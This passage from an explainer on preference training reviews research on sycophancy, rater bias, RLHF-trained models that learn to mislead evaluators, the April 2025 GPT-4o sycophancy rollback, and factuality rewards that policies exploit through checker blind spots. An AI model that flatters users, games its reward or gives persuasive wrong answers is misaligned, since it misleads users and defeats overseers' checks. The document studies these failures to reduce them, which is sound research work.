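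Model size alone can't explain the disagreement, because InstructGPT improved substantially at 6 billion parameters and the two largest models Li and colleagues tested are slightly bigger. Li and colleagues expect similar results in larger models, since earlier research found that larger models aren't inherently more trustworthy. But InstructGPT's large gain at 175 billion parameters is a reason to doubt that their truthfulness results would hold at that size.

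### Confident wording hides errors

A rater comparing two long answers can quickly see which is better organized, but finding a wrong date takes work. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much such errors affect overall ratings. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

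The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect. Factual errors and misstatements of information in the prompt had much smaller effects. Harmful content had no measurable effect, but the sample contained too little of it to support a firm conclusion.

Crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 versus 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). In some tests, the researchers showed them a response that the model had written for a different prompt. This made the response irrelevant but no less accurate, yet crowdworkers reported more factual errors. A bad overall impression of the response probably affected how they judged its facts.

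Hosking and colleagues then used hidden instructions to make models write either cautiously or with great authority. To estimate the true error rates, they checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive responses. They thought cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased.

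A reward model trained on such judgments could learn the same bias. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, although this doesn't show which caused the other. There is also some evidence that training makes the problem worse. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model at the same level of rated quality. The models differed in many other ways, so Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

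### Answers that agree with the user

A model is sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a user's mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the most affected and GPT-4 the least.

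To find out whether human preferences reward this behavior, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then estimated how each feature affected people's choices:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i\, \phi_i\right)$$

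Here φ is +1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and α is the feature's weight. This simple model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. People were also more likely to prefer truthful responses, all else being equal. No single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

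Even a preference this small can have a large effect after training. If agreement with the user raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, the difference in reward is log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. With a KL coefficient β of 0.1, the optimal policy makes the agreeable response *e*^2.4, or about 11, times as likely as an otherwise identical one. When the user is wrong, the reward for truthfulness favors disagreeing, and the outcome depends on whether agreement or truthfulness has the larger weight. Training also usually stops before the policy reaches the optimum.

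Sharma and colleagues tested this by selecting responses with the reward model behind Claude 2. As they selected more strongly for high scores, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They then gave the same reward model a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers. The responses it selected were more truthful, so the model could identify some truthful responses that it had not favored without that request.

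Later work suggests that people prefer agreement less strongly and less uniformly than this account implies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is often correct. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. On a separate set of 299 examples, the model's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the majority of human labels 92% of the time.

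They applied this method to Anthropic's comparisons and two other datasets. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people choose between responses from two models. Community Alignment collected choices from people in five countries to study differences in values. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative minus how often it was less agreeable.

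| Type of claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morality or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, the preference for agreement was stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. Much of that preference therefore rewarded responses for being right. Chatbot Arena's voters showed the reverse pattern. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the problem depends on who compares the responses, which examples they see and what question they answer. They also warn that a dataset full of valid claims could teach a reward model that agreement is good in general.

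They also tested language models that grade responses in place of people. They picked values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a grader favor sycophancy, and wrote grading criteria that either emphasized or suppressed each one. They then used these criteria to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO. After 1,000 steps, models trained with criteria that emphasized these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained with criteria that suppressed them. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

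These measurements cover preference data and grading criteria, not how often trained reward models score a pleasing falsehood above the truth. RewardBench 2's factuality questions come closer to measuring that, but their wrong answers contain all kinds of errors, so a high score doesn't show that a reward model would favor a response that corrects a confidently mistaken user.

### Wrong answers become more convincing

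Developers often test a model with the same kind of human judgment they used to train it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) checked whether people's approval still tracked correctness after training. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

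The researchers tried two reward models for the questions, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who mostly checked programs with a few easy tests.

The researchers then had people judge 250 problems per task, with 3 minutes for each question and 10 minutes for each program. The evaluators didn't know whether a response came from the model before or after RLHF.

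| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after (%) | Wrong responses judged correct, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9, 58.5 | 41.0, 65.1 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8, 48.2 | 46.7, 70.2 |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3, 45.7 | 29.6, 47.9 |

Approval rose in every case, but correctness barely improved. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. Wrong arguments became more consistent and seemed better supported, while wrong programs were harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests.

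The evaluators didn't make less effort after training. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward, the model gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

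The three-minute limit probably made the evaluators' errors more common, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too much for most people to read carefully in that time. But the people whose judgments of arguments were used to train one of the reward models had no time limit, so hurried feedback can't be the whole explanation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, because it made the model too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

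OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models with several rewards, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes each change looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favor agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

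This can happen with a weighted sum. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering reply 0.5 higher. If user ratings have a weight of 0.5, the honest reply wins by 0.05. If their weight rises to 0.8, the flattering reply wins by 0.1, even though the scores are the same.

Before OpenAI released the update, the automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user feedback. It finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had decided that something was wrong and changed the model's general instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

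OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch, even when user tests look good.

This is the developer's own early assessment, and no published experiments separate the effect of user ratings from that of the other changes. Thumbs-up ratings also differ from rankings because the user judges one response without comparing it with another. The incident still shows that a worse model can be popular, and that testing it on users may not reveal that it is worse.

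### Getting better rankings

Developers could tell raters to put truthfulness first when they rank responses for training. OpenAI gave that instruction only for InstructGPT's final evaluations. Such instructions can have side effects. OpenAI told its contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts, and it suspects this made InstructGPT hedge too much. One of the model's answers was that nobody could accurately predict what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. Instructions also can't help a rater who doesn't notice that a claim is false.

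More knowledgeable raters should notice more errors. Hosking and colleagues recommend using trained annotators who have an incentive to be accurate, or carefully combining several annotators' judgments of each response. In their experiment, the researchers themselves found errors that crowdworkers had missed. But Wen and colleagues hired experienced readers and programmers, and paid up to twice as much for correct judgments on the question-answering task. Training the model still made these evaluators' judgments less accurate. The study didn't compare evaluators with different levels of skill, so it can't show how much real experts would help.

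Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and checking the data before training. A developer could separate out the cases where the user is wrong and give more weight to comparisons in which raters preferred a correction. This would reduce the general reward for agreement without penalizing agreement with true claims.

Tools such as Sparrow's cited passages can make checking faster. A rater could also use a search engine to look for contrary evidence, read another model's critique pointing out possible errors, or read a debate between two models arguing for opposite answers. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of such aids hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors. The programmers in their own study could run the code and write tests for it, but still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. Looking up every claim in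 a long answer also takes a person a lot of time, so some developers use automatic fact-checking to rank responses.

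## Rankings and rewards built from fact-checking

Automatic fact-checkers can score every claim in thousands of responses. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier project in which professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes to check a single biography. Some developers turn the automatic scores into preference pairs and train with DPO, so the policy still learns from rankings, but no person has to make them. Others use the score directly as the reward in GRPO, without rankings. Both approaches have reduced measured hallucination far more reliably than general preference training, but the policy also learns from the checker's mistakes.

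### Ranking responses by their share of true claims

Tian and colleagues built their preference pairs in five steps.

1. Llama-1-7B wrote 10 short biographies of each of 296 people. It also wrote six answers to each of six questions about 150 medical conditions.
2. GPT-3.5 split every response into atomic claims.
3. An automatic method scored each claim, and the average became the response's truthfulness score.
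4. The researchers compared all responses to the same prompt two at a time and labeled the one with the higher score as preferred. Ten biographies give 45 pairs, so 296 people give up to 13,320. Ties dropped out.
5. They fine-tuned a model on the sampled responses, then trained it on the pairs with DPO.

For the third step, they tried two scoring methods. The first, FActScore, uses a small Llama model to judge whether Wikipedia supports each claim. The second needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns a claim into a question, such as "What year was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and Llama-1-7B answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest matching group. If 14 of the 20 answers give the same year, the claim scores 0.7, even if the response gave a different year. The score therefore measures how consistent the model's answers are, on the assumption that consistent answers are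 more likely to be correct. A popular falsehood that the model repeats consistently would also score well.

The table shows the average number of claims per response for Llama-2 7B on people and conditions that weren't in the training data. Llama-2-Chat is Meta's own version, trained with RLHF.

| Model | Biographies: correct | Biographies: wrong | Medical answers: correct | Medical answers: wrong |
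|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| DPO, Wikipedia scores | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO, consistency scores | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

In biographies, Llama-2-Chat made more correct claims than the SFT model but also more wrong ones. DPO with Wikipedia scores increased the number of correct claims and cut the number of wrong ones by more than half. Compared with Llama-2-Chat, it reduced the share of wrong claims by 58% in biographies and 40% in medical answers. Part of this advantage may come from specialization, since Llama-2-Chat is a general assistant and the DPO models were trained only on the task they were tested on. The gains were smaller when Tian and colleagues started from Llama-2-Chat. The share of correct claims rose from 74.8% to 83.1% in biographies and from 63.6% to 68.2% in medical answers.

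The researchers used FActScore both to create the training labels and to measure these results, so they also paid people to check the Llama-1 models' responses against Wikipedia. For biographies, precision rose from 58% to 85% in the human check and from 67% to 92% by FActScore. For medical answers, it rose from 66% to 84% in the human check and from 53% to 81% by FActScore. The improvement was therefore real, but FActScore overestimated it for medical answers.

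The trained models also wrote simpler, more direct sentences, and some biographies presented accurate facts out of chronological order. The score does not reward good storytelling. GPT-4 judged the model trained with Wikipedia scores less conversational than the SFT model on 77.5% of 40 Llama-1 samples and 65.6% of 32 Llama-2 samples.

### Why a model should learn from its own responses

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tested whether it is better to take the preferred responses from a more accurate source. They let Llama-2 7B consult retrieved documents while it wrote biographies, which made the biographies more accurate, and then trained the model to prefer them over biographies written from memory.

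| Llama-2 7B | Precision (%) | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Before training, with documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| DPO, its own most factual responses preferred | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, responses written with documents preferred | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Training on more accurate examples made the model much less accurate. Lin, Gao and colleagues suggest that the examples contained facts the model hadn't learned. A few hundred biographies can train it to include similar details about other people without teaching it those details, so it has to invent them. The two sets of responses may also have differed in style, and DPO can learn from any difference.

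*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. Training on preferred responses written with a reference document lowered the model's factuality score from 49.2% to 39.4%. Using responses from a different model raised the score to 59.4%, and using only its own responses raised it to 77.5%. These rankings seem to work mainly by making the model more likely to state facts it has already learned.

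### Keeping a separate factuality reward

A general assistant must also follow instructions, and most instructions don't ask for a biography. FLAME therefore has the model classify each instruction by whether it calls for a factual response. For example, "Give me a brief history of coffee" calls for a factual response, but a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon doesn't.

During SFT, the model learns from human responses to the non-factual instructions and from its own responses to the factual ones. It then writes several responses to each instruction. One reward model scores how well each response follows the instruction, and another scores the share of its claims that are correct when checked against retrieved text. Each score produces its own preference pairs, and DPO trains on both sets together. To keep the factuality pairs from rewarding unhelpful answers, the researchers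 discard any whose two responses differ by more than 0.5 in instruction-following score on a five-point scale.

The table shows the results for Llama-2 70B. The win rate compares each model with the one trained on ordinary SFT and instruction-following pairs.

| SFT | DPO pairs | Win rate (%) | Biography precision (%) | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 27.1 | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
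| Ordinary | Instruction following | 50.0 | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Ordinary | Factuality | 40.8 | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| Ordinary | Both | 51.7 | 44.9 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| FLAME | Instruction following | 50.4 | 46.3 | 24.0 | 28.7 |
| FLAME | Both | 51.2 | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Training on instruction-following pairs alone added more wrong claims than correct ones, and training on factuality pairs alone raised the win rate much less. Using both avoided most of this trade-off. The full method was 5.6 points more precise than ordinary training, and its win rate was no lower.

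The factuality reward accounts for only part of this gain. Precision rose by 4.0 points when only SFT was changed and by 2.6 points when only the factuality pairs were added. Lin, Gao and colleagues also tried summing the two rewards, with five times the weight on factuality. This gave 45.1% precision and a 50.1% win rate, compared with 44.9% and 51.7% when the rewards were kept separate, so separating them made little difference here.

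The choice of which instructions to build factuality pairs for mattered more. When the researchers built pairs for every instruction, including requests for fiction, precision rose by 1.8 points, but the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%.

### Judging each sentence

A response can win a comparison with three true sentences and one false one. DPO then raises the probability of all four. It also lowers the probability of any true sentences in the rejected response. Mask-DPO leaves these misleading sentences out of the loss:

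$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{true in } w} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i)} \;-\; \beta \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{false in } l} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_j)}\right)$$

Here *w* is the preferred response, *l* is the rejected one, and each probability is for a sentence given the prompt and the sentences before it. ANAH-v2, a model trained to detect hallucinations, labels every sentence true or false. The policy learns only from true sentences in the preferred response and false ones in the rejected response.

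Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 8,046 questions and tested it on 177 questions about other topics. With ANAH-v2 as the judge, ordinary DPO raised the share of sentences without hallucinations from 49.2% to 68.4%, and Mask-DPO raised it to 77.5%. ANAH-v2 had also chosen and labeled the training pairs, so the model may have learned some of ANAH-v2's errors. FActScore, which was not used in training, rose less, from 19.4% before training to 23.4% with DPO and 25.6% with Mask-DPO.

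Mask-DPO, which judges each sentence, raised precision from 30.3% to 39.4% on biographies, a task outside the training data. It did so by removing about half of the wrong claims (31.6 to 15.2), but it also removed more than a quarter of the correct ones (16.8 to 12.2). The method of Tian and colleagues, applied to the same model, had slightly lower precision (38.0%) but kept more correct claims (15.9).

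Gu and colleagues also found that, for the same number of pairs, covering more topics improved factuality more than asking more questions about the same topics.

### Correcting preferences for false answers

A developer may already have a large set of general preference data and want to keep using it to train a model to be helpful. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, correct such data instead of ranking new responses. For example, if an annotator judging answers about the capital of Australia prefers a confident paragraph about Sydney to the single word "Canberra", ordinary DPO would reinforce the false answer.

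Their method, F-DPO, has GPT-4o-mini label each response factual or hallucinated. If the preferred response is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the method swaps them. It leaves the order unchanged when both have the same label. It also changes the loss:

$$L_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\, \Delta h)\big)$$

In this formula, *m* is the preferred response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. After the swaps, Δ*h* is 1 if only the preferred response is factual, and 0 otherwise. λ is 100 in the main experiments.

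The penalty makes DPO's updates weaken later on pairs that differ in factuality, so the policy keeps learning from these pairs long after it has fitted the others. If β is 0.1, the weight on a pair's update under ordinary DPO starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.05 once *m* reaches 30. With λ at 100, the weight is still above 0.99 at that point and doesn't fall to 0.5 until *m* reaches 100.

The researchers trained on 45,000 pairs, including some made by having a model add false claims to a correct response. GPT-4o-mini then scored each policy's responses from 0 to 10. The table shows the percentage of each policy's responses that scored below 5.

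| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 |

Ordinary DPO increased hallucination in five of the seven models, which is more evidence that general preferences can reward false answers. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO in all seven, but Gemma-2-2B was still worse than before training.

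Swapping the labels and adding the penalty both helped. On Qwen2.5-14B, swapping alone gave a rate of 3.6%, the penalty alone 3.2%, and the two together 0.8%. On Qwen3-8B, most of the improvement came from the penalty, while on Gemma-2-9B swapping alone was slightly better than using both.

GPT-4o-mini labeled the training data and graded the results, so some of the gain may reflect its own errors. Its scores correlated at 0.8 with human judgments on a sample of responses. F-DPO also raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 50.0% to 58.5%, compared with 47.2% for ordinary DPO. That test doesn't depend on GPT-4o-mini, but this is its multiple-choice version, where a model may be able to pick the right answer from surface cues.

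### Using the score as a reward

GRPO needs a score for every new response while training is running. The original VeriScore program took about two minutes to check one response. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reduced this to under five seconds by checking claims in parallel, which made online training practical. Their reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,y \succ y_{\text{ref}}\,]$$

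where *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims. The last term adds μ if a language model prefers the response to a reference model's answer. A response in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

The first term, factual precision with 1 added to the denominator, discourages unsupported claims. Precision alone can favor a policy that says very little, since one safe claim is easier to get right than 50. The second term rewards additional supported claims, with diminishing returns. Going from one supported claim to two raises the logarithm by 0.41, while going from 30 to 31 raises it by only 0.03.

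A policy could satisfy the first two terms with true statements about something other than the question. In an early experiment, the researchers asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model answered that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The third term discourages this, because such an answer should lose to one that addresses the question.

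The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with several versions of the reward and averaged the results over six tests. GPT-4o produced the win rates by comparing each response with the starting model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
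| Precision and detail, λ = 0.01 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The paper's main result, a hallucination rate 23.1 points lower and 23% more supported claims, comes from the run that used only precision and relevance, with λ set to 0. The policy became more detailed even without the detail term, perhaps because of the 1 in the denominator of the precision score. A response whose only claim is supported scores 0.5 for precision, while one with 30 out of 30 claims supported scores 0.97.

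The policy with the highest precision in the table had the lowest win rate. It had learned to add general statements that were true but less relevant, so anyone choosing a model by factuality scores alone would have chosen the wrong one. The relevance term largely fixed this, unless the detail term had too much weight.

Offline DPO, with pairs chosen for precision, reached almost the same precision as the main GRPO run (67.8%), but its win rate was only 37.8%, compared with 54.4% for the main GRPO run. This isn't a fair test of online training, because the DPO pairs didn't take relevance into account. GRPO with the precision reward alone had a win rate of 43.5%, so most of the difference in win rate seems to come from the relevance term.

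### Rewarding only responses with no detected errors

Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward), a method by Chen, Asai and colleagues, gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. Before training, the researchers collect up to 10 web pages for each prompt. During training, Qwen3-32B compares the policy's whole response with the most relevant passages and gives it a 0 if it finds any contradiction.

The formula for the optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by *e*^(*r*/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Two responses with a reward of 1 get the same multiplier, so the odds between them don't change:

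$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)\, e^{1/\beta}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)\, e^{1/\beta}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

Suppose the reference model writes a detailed correct answer 15% of the time, a brief correct answer 5% of the time and a false answer 80% of the time. With β at 0.5, the optimal probabilities are 49%, 16% and 35%, so the detailed answer is still three times as likely as the brief one. Chen, Asai and colleagues report a theoretical result of this kind in the abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

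A continuous reward can change these odds. If two entirely true answers make 10 claims each, and a search finds support for all 10 claims in one but only seven in the other, VeriScore gives them 1.0 and 0.7. With β at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the first answer over the second by *e*³, or about 20. Binary RAR gives both the same reward as long as no document contradicts them.

Responses can still get shorter when these odds are preserved. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being true, a response with five claims has a 77% chance of being free of errors, and one with 30 claims has a 21% chance, so removing responses with errors favors short ones. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 after training, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the lost claims were wrong.

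The table shows Qwen3-8B's hallucination rates and its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges general responses. The long-form column averages the rates on biographies and a second test. The short-answer column gives the percentage of questions answered incorrectly.

| Training | Biographies (%) | Long-form average (%) | Short answers (%) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
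| DPO, pairs ranked by VeriScore | 66.9 | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO, general quality reward | 80.4 | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| GRPO, VeriScore reward | 51.7 | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 45.8 | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

Binary RAR reduced hallucination most, and it lowered the starting model's AlpacaEval score by only 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for the VeriScore reward. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, which started at 41.7, the VeriScore reward lowered the score less, to 38.4, while Binary RAR raised it to 43.0.

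As the paper describes it, this VeriScore reward lacks the detail and relevance terms that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use. When they trained a policy on precision alone, it also became less helpful, and adding the relevance term fixed this. The comparison therefore shows that Binary RAR beats a plain VeriScore reward, but not that it beats their full method.

A reward of 0 or 1 isn't enough by itself. When Chen, Asai and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to any response with a VeriScore above 0.5, general quality still suffered. Rewarding the share of claims that no document contradicted led the policy to write correct but less relevant statements. Rewarding a factuality rating from 0 to 10 let the policy exploit the checker's bias toward certain styles. Binary RAR also failed in one test with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), where the policy wrote very short, uninformative responses. Raising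 β to 0.003 prevented this.

### Rewards for "I don't know"

A policy that hasn't learned a fact can guess or respond "I don't know" when asked for it. If only correct answers earn a reward, a guess never scores lower than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues criticize most tests of language models for this, and propose giving the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The same scale could serve as a reward. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *c* points, and *p* is the chance that an answer is right, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. This is more than the 0 points for "I don't know" when *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*).

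| Reward | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering is better if the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | 0 | 0 | Above 0% |
| Equal penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −1 | Above 50% |
| Threshold of 75% | 1 | 0 | −3 | Above 75% |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |

Binary RAR gives "I don't know" the same reward as a correct answer, because admitting ignorance contradicts nothing. A policy that never answered would get the maximum reward. Only the KL penalty prevents this, by discouraging the policy from abandoning answers that the original model gave confidently.

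Qwen3-8B learned to abstain selectively. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it declined to answer 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it declined 27.5% of the time, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. It also declined some questions it would have answered correctly, but the overall share of questions answered correctly fell by less than 15% in relative terms. When the researchers told it to make its best guess, it was about as accurate as before training, so training hadn't removed its ability to answer.

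The policy can't check its answers to new questions against documents, so it needs some internal signal that it is likely to be wrong. Tian and colleagues' consistency scores rely on the same kind of signal. Neither method is likely to help much with mistakes the model makes confidently.

### When the checker is wrong

Checkers make opposite errors depending on whether they look for support or contradiction. VeriScore penalizes a true claim if the search finds no support for it, while Binary RAR accepts a false claim if no document contradicts it. Binary RAR also searches only pages collected before training, so a policy could exploit it by making false claims too obscure or off-topic for those pages to cover.

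The formula for the optimal policy shows how much such errors could matter. Suppose 20% of the original model's responses are free of errors, and the checker misses the errors in a tenth of the others. It then accepts 28% of all responses, including 8% that contain errors. With a very weak KL penalty, the optimal policy writes only accepted responses, so 8 in 28, or 29%, of its responses contain errors, compared with 80% for the original model. Testing the policy with the same checker would reveal none of these errors.

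The risk of hidden errors therefore depends on how different the training and testing methods are.

| Method | What the policy learns from | Checker in training | Checker in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Preference pairs | FActScore or the model's consistency | FActScore, people |
| FLAME | Preference pairs | Claims compared with retrieved text | FActScore |
| Mask-DPO | Preference pairs with some sentences removed | ANAH-v2 | ANAH-v2, FActScore |
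| F-DPO | Existing preference pairs, corrected | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, TruthfulQA |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | A score | VeriScore, run with Llama 3.3 | VeriScore, run with its original models |
| Binary RAR | A score | Qwen3-32B, whole response at once | GPT-4.1 models, one claim at a time |

Binary RAR's long-form results are more convincing in this respect because the test used different models and a different procedure from the training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested with different models but the same procedure as in training, and acknowledge that the policy may have adapted to VeriScore's quirks. They did not have people check the responses, citing an estimated cost of $4 per response. Of these methods, the 2023 method has the most direct evidence that people also find fewer false claims after training.

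## Effects on coherence and general ability

Training that makes a policy less toxic or more accurate can make it worse in other ways. The policy may exploit errors in the reward model, lose skills, say less, or give much the same response every time. These problems have different causes, and fixing one can make another worse.

### Over-optimization

As training raises the scores that the reward model gives to responses, their actual quality usually improves at first and then declines. This is called over-optimization, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

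In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward rises and then falls as a policy is trained against a reward model. Having people rate enough responses would have cost too much, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO against each smaller model and tracked the true reward.

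Bai and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by *d*, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. When the policy changes slightly, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change and the reward grows in proportion to the change, so reward at first rises almost linearly with *d*. They found this roughly linear relation early in all their training runs. However, their reward was the reward model's score, so the relation doesn't show how long the actual quality of the responses kept improving.

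Gao and colleagues found that the true reward follows a curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at *d* = *e*^(*a*/*b* − 1). The table uses invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4.

| *d* | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

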